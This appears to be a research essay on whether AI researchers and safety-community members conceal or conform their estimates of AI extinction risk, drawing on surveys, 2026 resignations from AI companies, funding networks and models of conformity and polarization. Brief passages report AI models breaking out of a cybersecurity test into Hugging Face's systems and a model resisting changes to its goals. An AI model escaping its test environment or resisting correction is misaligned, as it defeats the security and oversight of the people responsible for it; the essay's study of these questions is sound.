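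The AI Impacts results give this reply some support. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe from AI in general. Yet the question about losing control had the higher median. People favour round numbers, so a modest shift in the answers could move a median from 5 to 10 per cent, but if people had firm estimates, their answers shouldn't shift in that direction at all. The median of 5 per cent among people who had barely thought about the subject is evidence against a biased sample, but it also suggests that 5 per cent is a figure people give when they have no estimate.

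A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect of wording. When they gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts answers that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1 per cent would have entered 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. Their numbers should have been much lower if thinking about small probabilities sharply reduced estimates.

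We would expect a researcher who is hiding a firm estimate to bring up the danger when it is safe, and one who has no estimate to talk mostly about other things. The UCL answers fit the second description better for machine learning as a whole, but there is direct testimony that people at the leading AI companies talk about the danger.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on PBS that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but soon concluded that no private company could do this work safely. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI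 far more capable than people, which would go on to improve itself.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Coxon as writing in the post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed this 83 minutes later, judging by the timestamps on the posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put his own estimate of the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* notes that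 he also said the risk from current models was low.

Others followed within about a day:

- Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause extinction within a few years and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.
- Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers.
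- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities of literal extinction were, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.
- Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

Only one of these five, Hubinger, gave a probability. Wolfe's answer shows that a person can be frightened without having a probability estimate, which supports the reply to Bensinger.

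These posts support Coxon's claim about what people at the companies believe much better than his claim that senior people tone those beliefs down in public. None of the posts compares an executive's private remark with a milder public one, and some leaders had already given high figures publicly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 per cent. Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, but news readers could easily have learned before September that Anthropic's leadership considered the danger serious.

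People in the field also don't seem to have hidden the fear from colleagues. A researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that it was a common subject at Silicon Valley parties, and that a majority would say there was "some chance" of AI killing everyone. (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) summarises the report.) "Some chance" could mean 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Still, people in the field seem to know one another's views but speak differently to outsiders.

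Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI directly disputed the extinction estimates at first. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about unprecedented risks, and that the industry should adopt a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not immediately responded. By 16 September, CNN was reporting that dozens of people in the industry had publicly supported Coxon, and that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies.

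### Why so many spoke at once

From Kuran's thresholds, we would expect a burst of warnings after one person speaks, but people had already been speaking for years. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the best-known cases. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

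In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to slow AI development deliberately. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. So it was already fairly safe to call for a slower pace before Coxon resigned, though signing the letter didn't commit anyone to a particular risk estimate.

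Coxon's post had a similar message to Leike's and Sharma's, but the audience had changed. Coxon's drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg thinks public anger over data centres had made people more receptive. He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term coined by Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the process by which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

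In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups to spread the word, and he considers this normal practice. If he is right, some of the clustering came from organisation rather than from people discovering that it was safe to speak. The two explanations could both be true, since a planned announcement can also encourage people who knew nothing about the plan.

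### Marketing, or a small circle

Sceptics suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, raise their valuations and bring in regulation that favours the leading firms. Anthropic was preparing a share listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. If the sceptics are right, staff's private estimates of the risk are lower than their public ones.

Coxon fits this reading badly. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival and that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing". But Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do it once the listing had made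 them rich. The anonymous staff who described the same fears to CNN got no personal attention for it, though they may also have owned shares.

Lambert accepts that Coxon is sincere and that a substantial group at the leading companies agrees with him, but he doubts their judgement. He says people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" in surroundings that distort their sense of technical progress. He takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation is an influence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly describes an Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day and spends nights and weekends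 with like-minded people.

On this account, Hubinger's figure was normal to say where he works and shocking only to outsiders. That would make it a poor example of a suppressed estimate, but it would not make it wrong. People at these companies see unreleased models, so their agreement may come from shared evidence as well as from working together. Lambert supports his description by saying that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree with it, but friends on either side of the question can share an outlook.

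Some outsiders see the same events as a familiar security problem. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits, who calls the recent incidents in general "security incidents" and thinks better security practice is the more attainable place to start. He also declines to predict the future. Nothing suggests that Dinaburg is holding back a higher estimate, and his profession gives him good reason to treat a break-in as a security problem.

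### Watered-down warnings in politics

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks people trying to persuade governments understate risk the most. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

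Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them friends, to say openly that AI threatens extinction. They chose milder language, and the governor vetoed the bill. One drafter concluded that the bill should have been milder still. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because nobody who feared extinction would ask only for annual reports. He concedes that the veto is consistent with both views.

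Soares also cites the reception of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as evidence that frankness works. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He admits that most people in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it publicly. This is a clearer case of a gap between private and public views than anything in his account of the policy workers.

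Those workers mostly change the subject instead of lying. Someone who fears superintelligence but talks to senators about bioweapons may be sincere about bioweapons. This isn't preference falsification in Kuran's sense. She may not be conforming either, if she chose bioweapons because she thinks they are more likely to win a senator's attention. Soares suspects that many people confuse this strategic motive with the urge to conform, and take their own discomfort at saying something strange as proof that others would react badly.

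*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* drew several kinds of disagreement in its comments. In it, Soares had suggested that advocates sound hesitant because they get caught up in disputes over whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent, and forget that they all consider the situation reckless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was "pretty skeptical" that this had much effect, and said he knew of nobody who spoke timidly to officials for that reason. He doubted this cause, but not necessarily the timidity itself. Another commenter found even this narrow claim implausible, because it is hard to speak one's convictions when the stakes feel high, and few people do it consistently.

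Shlegeris also thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. Another commenter gave an honest reason for moderation. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent can imagine many ways a campaign to stop AI would make things worse, so she can't sincerely say "this should stop" without specifying what should happen next. The commenter compared her to Iranian leftists who correctly said that the Shah's regime should end, and then got something they hadn't wanted.

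Almost all of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who know one another, and Soares and his critics may have attended different meetings. A colleague who sounds cautious to Soares may just have a lower estimate of the risk than he does. No one can tell whether she is understating her estimate without knowing what she privately believes.

### What speaking costs

Someone who speaks out at an AI company may lose money, their position and the goodwill of colleagues. In the best-documented example, Coxon gave up all his shares because he left Anthropic before the six months required for any to vest. Axios notes that people who left earlier, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares.

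Some companies have also used contracts to discourage criticism. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares that had already vested. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the promise. While the terms applied, former employees' silence was very weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

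Harm to reputation is harder to measure. Lambert reports that several factions attacked Coxon personally, over details of his account and his private characteristics. The colleagues who supported him were also criticized. Zeteo asked what had taken them so long, and Newport called their rhetoric "deranged". A frank estimate can therefore bring hostility both from people who think it absurd and from people who take it seriously and want to know why the speaker still works at an AI company.

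Speaking out may also become riskier over time. The former employee who spoke to CNN expected staff to lose bargaining power as AI learns to do their jobs. That gives worried employees a reason to speak now, and could produce a cluster of warnings even if social pressure hadn't changed.

Legal protection for employees who speak out is limited. California's SB 53, passed in 2025 after SB 1047 failed, forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might well not qualify, and a post on X is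 not a protected channel. The act would therefore not protect an employee who just wants to say publicly that she puts extinction at 10 per cent.

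## Are low risk estimates held back among people who work on AI safety?

At an organisation founded to prevent extinction, it is awkward to say that extinction is very unlikely, because colleagues who were convinced would have much less reason to do their jobs. An employee of an AI company may instead suffer for saying that extinction is likely.

### Funders, friends and forums

Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. People also move among a few employers. The founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, came from the leading AI companies, and others there came from Coefficient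 Giving and from groups that advise donors and job-seekers. In the Bay Area, researchers, funders and company staff are often friends or couples.

The same person may therefore influence a researcher's next grant, recommend her for a job and invite her to dinner. If she has few friends or colleagues outside AI safety, that person's approval is hard to replace.

Many AI safety researchers publish on LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately and took up AI risk early. To join its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Readers also vote on posts. The membership rule and the voting give newcomers a reason to write what established members like, but they also filter out poor work. Transformer reports no data on whether sceptical posts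 fare worse.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine its forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through forums and career advice. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and then builds language models at a company while reading safety papers on the same forums. Her reading, career and sense of what matters would all come from one community. The study describes how such a community sustains itself, but doesn't compare what members say with what they privately think, so it cannot show that anyone misstates a risk estimate.

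### Borrowed estimates

Members may also give similar estimates because they trust the same people. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who forecast when very capable AI would arrive had worked out the forecast themselves, and that everything the community knew on the subject might come from about ten people.

Clarke then helped run a survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said whose views on timelines they relied on most. The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were "my own" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast for Open Philanthropy. A reader suggested that people claim to have their own view because others admire having one. If so, members of this community hide how much they defer in order to fit in.

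Deferring to someone who knows more is reasonable, and reporting the result is honest, but listeners are misled when they count the same judgement many times. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 30 per cent, and twenty newcomers would each say 2 per cent on their own. If each newcomer gives the expert's view and her own equal weight, all twenty say 16 per cent. A listener who treats the 21 estimates as independent gets an average of about 17 per cent, although the average of the 21 people's own estimates is about 3 per cent. Clarke's remedy is for people to say whom they are relying on.

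An employee of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, said they had reached a risk estimate of about 5 per cent partly by deferring "at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and give high figures. The employee worried that this rewards exaggeration. If listeners halve whatever they hear, someone who wants them to believe 20 per cent has to say 40. Another reader didn't see anyone exaggerating in this way, but suspected that 5 per cent had come to mean "can't rule it out", because hardly anyone gave figures such as 0.1 per cent.

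McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI safety for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and at least four complained that people adopt the views of a small elite too readily. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, thought many probably did so without realising it. An anonymous survey would not reveal this kind of influence, since people influenced this way sincerely believe what they say.

People also dispute whether the elite deserves such trust. *The AI people have been right a lot* defends that trust by pointing to the elite's record. A long-time sceptic replied in the comments that doubt had been fair, because there was no clear evidence that the AI safety movement had improved the course of AI. The same reader mentioned not wanting to take "the ego hit" of admitting a mistake, which is a pressure towards low estimates that doesn't come from colleagues. A good record on how fast AI improves would justify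 deference on that question, but much less on extinction, because nobody has a record on it.

### Pressure to accept an argument

The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives the most specific testimony in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He put the chance of doom at around 10 per cent and thought that estimates of 70 or 80 per cent within our lifetimes were probably wrong. He wrote that he felt pressure in his social circle to accept Nate Soares's case against a method used by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

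Carlsmith splits a catastrophe into steps that must all happen and multiplies their probabilities. With three steps at 50 per cent each, the risk is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. Soares thinks this method is biased towards low answers, and that any one of several failures could be enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, humanity might have less than 20 years to prepare, the technical problem might not be fairly easy, or researchers might not take it seriously enough. If three such failures are independent and each 50 per cent likely, and any one is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. So two people who are equally unsure about every part of the problem can reach estimates of 12.5 and 87.5 per cent.

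Sempere accepted that multiplying the probabilities of several steps might make a risk estimate too low. But the estimate might also be low because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, and he wanted to give some probability to each explanation. He felt that people around him treated the question as settled because Soares had addressed it in a blog post.

Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, agreed in reply that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debunked the idea that reasoning in multiple steps is reliable in general. He thought Soares had also made good arguments against the idea that an AI catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, but that "debunked" was too strong a word there. If people in Sempere's circle were saying that idea had been debunked, Bensinger wrote, Sempere deserved credit for resisting. A forum member who writes as Violet Hour had also openly disputed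 Soares's argument, pointing out that it works only if each failure alone makes doom likely, which nobody had shown.

Sempere's essay is good evidence that he felt pressure, but he still published his doubts and his risk estimate under his own name. He also warned that he was largely reacting to views he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held.

Sempere makes a more serious charge about recruitment. He had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. He quotes a CFAR co-founder, who had since left, as saying that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people scared about AI risk. Bensinger, who had attended two CFAR workshops, said neither had seemed dishonest and that he had heard conflicting accounts of CFAR. According to Sempere, an ESPR instructor said the camp had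 separated from CFAR after 2019 and tried to correct such problems.

Sempere also noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often raise their estimates. Conformity pressure would have this effect, but so would hearing better arguments. Bensinger says that the idea of AI overthrowing humanity had sounded very strange to him too, and that time and being around informed people helped him weigh it properly. He accepts that there is some social pressure within the community but thinks there is more pressure in the opposite direction outside it.

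### What happened to dissenters

Of the people in these accounts, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reported the worst consequences, after they wrote a paper criticising the methods of existential risk research. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer writes that they lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified. Even an unjustified fear can keep people quiet, but their paper was about methods, so the case is little evidence about the penalty for a low estimate. One reader also thought that some of the opposition sounded like ordinary criticism from people Cremer and Kemp had asked to review a draft.

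When asked for examples of suppressed work, another group of critics answered that there were naturally few, because people who fear the consequences don't publish. Slee's objection to Kuran applies here too, since a community with nothing to suppress would also have few examples. The comments on the critics' post were better evidence, because several people said there that they had kept quiet on particular issues for fear of losing funding or access.

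A commenter on Transformer wrote that people in these organisations who reject "the doom thinking" about AI are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another reader strongly agreed. Neither described an incident that anyone could check.

Better-known researchers have fared well enough to keep arguing in public. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who works on AI safety, wrote in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that AI systems are basically turning out to want what their developers intend, and that he was becoming more convinced of this. He invited readers to attack his weak points, and they did. One called his picture "a little too rosy" and objected that he had given too little weight to experiments in which a model resisted changes to its goals, but still gave about a 40 per cent chance that current methods, pursued hard, would be enough. They were arguing about evidence, and there was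 no sign that anyone wanted Garriga-Alonso out of the field.

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, set out weaknesses in the standard argument for catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She has also suggested that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. Donors associated with effective altruism have supported AI Impacts, so their money has helped pay for criticism of their own concerns. Their money has also paid for criticism of the community through Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

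These examples support the defence that dissent is possible and funders tolerate it. But Grace and Garriga-Alonso were established before they published these doubts, whereas Cremer called herself and Kemp early-career researchers. Grace and Transformer also treat AI risk as an important subject. We can't tell from their experience what would happen to a junior grant-holder who concluded that the risk was one in a thousand.

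After three people left a forecasting organisation for a start-up, a forum member argued in *casebash's Shortform* that such organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, and called the episode "a massive burning of the commons". The member was objecting to the new venture, not to anyone's risk estimate. Still, forecasters who see little danger are probably more willing to join such a venture, so stricter hiring could exclude some of them. Another participant saw an incentive in the other direction, since optimists can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic.

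### What members say in surveys

Surveys of the community are much smaller than those of machine learning as a whole.

| | Bensinger's survey | Second survey | Summit survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2021 | Published 2021 | February 2026 |
| Answers | 44 | 75 | 59 |
| Who answered | Staff of safety groups and AI companies, and people who had recently left OpenAI | Researchers at a wider range of safety and governance groups | People attending the Summit on Existential Security |
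| Question | Will the future be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended? | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe? | Will humans go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, from any cause? |
| Median | 30 per cent | 10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Mean | 40 per cent | 23 per cent | 34 per cent |

Bensinger sent his survey to about 117 people, and 38 per cent replied. He also asked about harm from too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 per cent and the mean was 30. One respondent answered about 2 per cent to both questions, and another answered 98 and 96.

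The second survey covered every kind of AI catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, so its estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were much lower. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, but only 1 of 43 in the other survey. Some of Bensinger's respondents may have leaned towards his own high estimate, but he pointed out that the other survey's design could have pushed answers down. Its list of possible answers had fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers look normal.

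At the 2026 summit, the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent and the full range from 5 to 95. Such a wide spread is hard to reconcile with strong pressure towards a single norm. Suppose all 59 people shaded their answers towards 25 per cent, each giving that norm a weight w. The person who said 95 per cent would then have a private estimate of (95 − 25w)/(1 − w), which is impossibly above 100 per cent once w passes about 0.07.

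However, people who give extreme estimates may be the ones who care least about fitting in, and the rest could still be adjusting their answers a good deal. A wide spread can also be made up of several tight clusters, each with its own norm. On the question in the table, Bensinger's MIRI respondents averaged 80 per cent, while those who named another employer averaged 28 per cent. There might also be pressure only against very low estimates, so that a community could welcome any answer from 5 to 95 per cent and still disapprove of 0.1 per cent. Nobody in the published summit results went below 5 per cent, though people who think the risk is tiny also have little reason to attend.

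A critic of the summit survey said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent supporters of those ideas and then polled them. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which seemed to go against the community's traditional view. Several widely read memos had urged more attention to people using AI to seize power, and 73 per cent of respondents wanted more resources for that. The critic argued that even an apparent departure from the old consensus could reflect what prominent members of the community now think. The organiser replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

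### What members think the others believe

Some people who work on AI safety may keep low risk estimates to themselves if they overestimate how worried their colleagues are. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* offers some evidence of such mistakes. In 2024 the company surveyed roughly 125 alignment researchers, asking for their own opinions and their guesses about the community's. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) within five years, but they thought their colleagues did.

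AE Studio found a similar error among about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. They rated how promising various causes were on a five-point scale, giving AI risk an average of 3.84 but predicting that the community would give it 4.43. Their predictions matched the causes that received the most money better than their own ratings did. AE Studio suggests that members inferred the community's priorities from those of its main funders, which could happen without anyone hiding an opinion. The alignment researchers did accurately predict which lines of research their colleagues favoured.

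Errors in predicting other people's risk estimates go in both directions. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10 per cent. In his survey, 11 of 19 (58 per cent) did. A reader commenting on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* forecast a median of about 5 per cent for a question where the actual median was 20. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* cites members' very different ideas of where the alignment community stands as a reason for polling them. People who disagree this much about the norm can't all be adjusting their stated estimates towards the same number.

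### Pressure against the highest estimates

Some members complain that the community discourages pessimism. A reader of Bensinger's results recalled giving unusually low probabilities in two conversations with people who might have found high ones off-putting, and noticing this only afterwards. The same person had answered 65 per cent in another survey, probably an anonymous one, despite feeling odd about it when reputable effective altruists might say 10. Bensinger listed reasons for such caution. Someone who calls a risk small but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. Pessimists may also fear causing a panic or being accused of it.

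McLean's interviewees were divided. Four thought that some people in AI safety pushed overly extreme or strange views, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong. But David Krueger, an AI professor, thought that people were too scared to say things like "AI might take over". Soares made a similar complaint about policy workers.

If members of the AI safety community overstated the risk to please one another, their anonymous estimates should be lower than their public ones. A reader who collects published estimates compared the results of Bensinger's anonymous survey with about 15 earlier estimates, and they ranked roughly fourth highest. If anything, this suggests that members understate the risk in public. But the reader noted that three other anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than Bensinger's, and the questions and respondents differed from one estimate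 to the next. Members may also lower their public estimates because many outsiders find high numbers absurd. Nobody seems to have compared what the same members say anonymously with what they tell their colleagues, which would be a much better test of pressure inside the community.

A high estimate is clearly acceptable from some people. In the discussion of the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He did so publicly, on the same community forum where Sempere had given his 10 per cent.

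## How could pressure be told apart from other causes of agreement?

Everyone in a safety group may call the risk high, or everyone in a machine learning department may call it low, without any conformity pressure. Such agreement has at least five other possible causes, and in all of them people say what they think. Their answers should therefore be much the same in public and in private, whereas conformity pressure should make the two differ. Each cause also leads to its own prediction.

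| Cause of agreement | What it predicts that conformity doesn't |
|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Outsiders who see the same evidence move towards the group's view |
| Strong prior beliefs | Members respond to new evidence but need a lot of it, whoever supplies it |
| Distrust of outsiders' evidence | Members believe a result from a colleague that they would dismiss from an outsider |
| Selection | Members held the view before they joined, and those who left had already changed their minds |
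| Unequal familiarity with the arguments | People change their minds once they learn the arguments |

Employees of AI companies see models that the public doesn't, which may be why many of them are frightened. If so, outside researchers who spend a few weeks testing those models should become more frightened too.

Strong prior beliefs can look like stubbornness or cowardice. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 40 per cent, and both learn of a result that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each researcher's odds by ten, giving probabilities of about 9 and 87 per cent. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap between them has doubled. Someone who saw only that the first researcher's figure was still fairly low might wrongly suspect her of deferring to her department.

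Selection can make a group uniform without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young researchers put the risk above 20 per cent, and a safety group attracts half of those 100 but only one in fifty of the others. The group would have 50 + 18 = 68 members, 74 per cent of whom put the risk above 20 per cent. Selection also affects surveys. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he had declined to take the AI Impacts survey because of its framing, so its results don't include his views. Pressure can also cause selection. If a sceptic leaves because her colleagues made her uncomfortable, the remaining members agree sincerely, so a study of selection would have to ask people why they left.

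### When each side doubts the other's data

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models a community that splits even though nobody in it wants to fit in. Its real-life example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Most physicians think a short course of antibiotics cures it, but some believe it can persist and treat it for much longer. Both camps see patients and read the same articles. The majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect their critics of serving industry.

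Agents in the model know that arm A succeeds half the time, but not whether arm B is slightly better or slightly worse. Everyone sees everyone's results. How far an agent trusts a colleague's results depends on d, the distance between their credences that B is better, and on a number m that sets how quickly trust falls with distance. O'Connor and Weatherall use Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. With their formula for trust, it simplifies to

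new credence = old credence + (1 − md) × (credence with full trust − old credence)

When md reaches 1, the agent ignores the colleague altogether.

Suppose m is 2 and B's success rate is either 0.6 or 0.4. An agent with a credence of 0.6 tries B ten times and gets seven successes, which raises her credence to 0.88. A colleague who starts at 0.3 would rise to 0.68 if she trusted this result fully. Because their credences started 0.3 apart, she moves only 40 per cent of the way, to 0.45. Both have moved in the same direction, but the distance between them has grown to 0.43, so the colleague will trust the agent's next result less. A more sceptical colleague, who starts at 0.2, rises only to 0.27. She is now 0.61 away from the first agent and ignores all her later reports. Because she thinks B is worse, she never tries it herself.

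This kind of split can last only if m is above 1. When m is 1, everybody eventually agrees, but it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the communities polarized, 40 per cent agreed on the better arm and 10 per cent on the worse one, though they warn against taking these shares too seriously. Greater distrust left more agents with the wrong belief. The results were usually even worse when agents treated a distant colleague's report as a reason to believe the opposite.

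Distrust needs a different remedy from conformity. In Weatherall and O'Connor's conformity model, the agent between two cliques knew that B was better but lacked allies or privacy. A secret ballot would not help the sceptics in the distrust model, because they already say what they think, and extra links would not help because they already hear from everyone. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral party to review the evidence, such as independent researchers convened by the US National Science Foundation. The sceptic at 0.27 ignores a colleague at 0.88, but a reviewer at 0.6 would shift her opinion about a third as far as one she fully trusted. The reviewer would have to report early, because trust in this model depends only on present opinions, and the sceptic would also ignore a reviewer whom the evidence had fully convinced.

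Distrust is sometimes deserved. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the research committee that tobacco firms set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results. A safety researcher who discounts reassuring results from an AI company may be reasonably allowing for the company's interests, and so may a machine learning researcher who discounts alarming results from a safety group. Researchers could measure how much people discount results because of their source by showing them the same result, attributing it at random to a company or a safety group, and asking for their estimates confidentially.

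### Knowing the arguments

People may also disagree about AI risk because some have never heard the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or professional experience in AI. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

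One question was about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of it, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract's claim that only 21 per cent had heard of it contradicts the paper's own results.) People who knew the concept better were less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent (the correlation squared) of the variation in that opinion.

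Some of the other differences look larger. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than humans), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about a quarter of the sample knew the term, so the 15 per cent is three or four people.

These correlations can't show that learning the arguments makes people worried. People who are already worried may read more about AI safety. Conformity could also produce the same correlations, since spending time with safety researchers could teach people the researchers' vocabulary and, separately, pressure them to share the researchers' view.

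Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither catastrophe nor human-level AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. This is slight evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause, but the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text.

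The survey suggests that much of the disagreement is sincere, because Field collected no personal information and the groups still differed sharply. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But the comparison is fragile, because the survey probably included only seven safety researchers (all their averages are multiples of 1/7).

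### Braghieri's experiment as a model

A direct test would ask similar people the same question, randomly assigning some to answer under their names and others to answer anonymously. Braghieri's study of students did roughly this, and several features of its design would suit a study of risk estimates.

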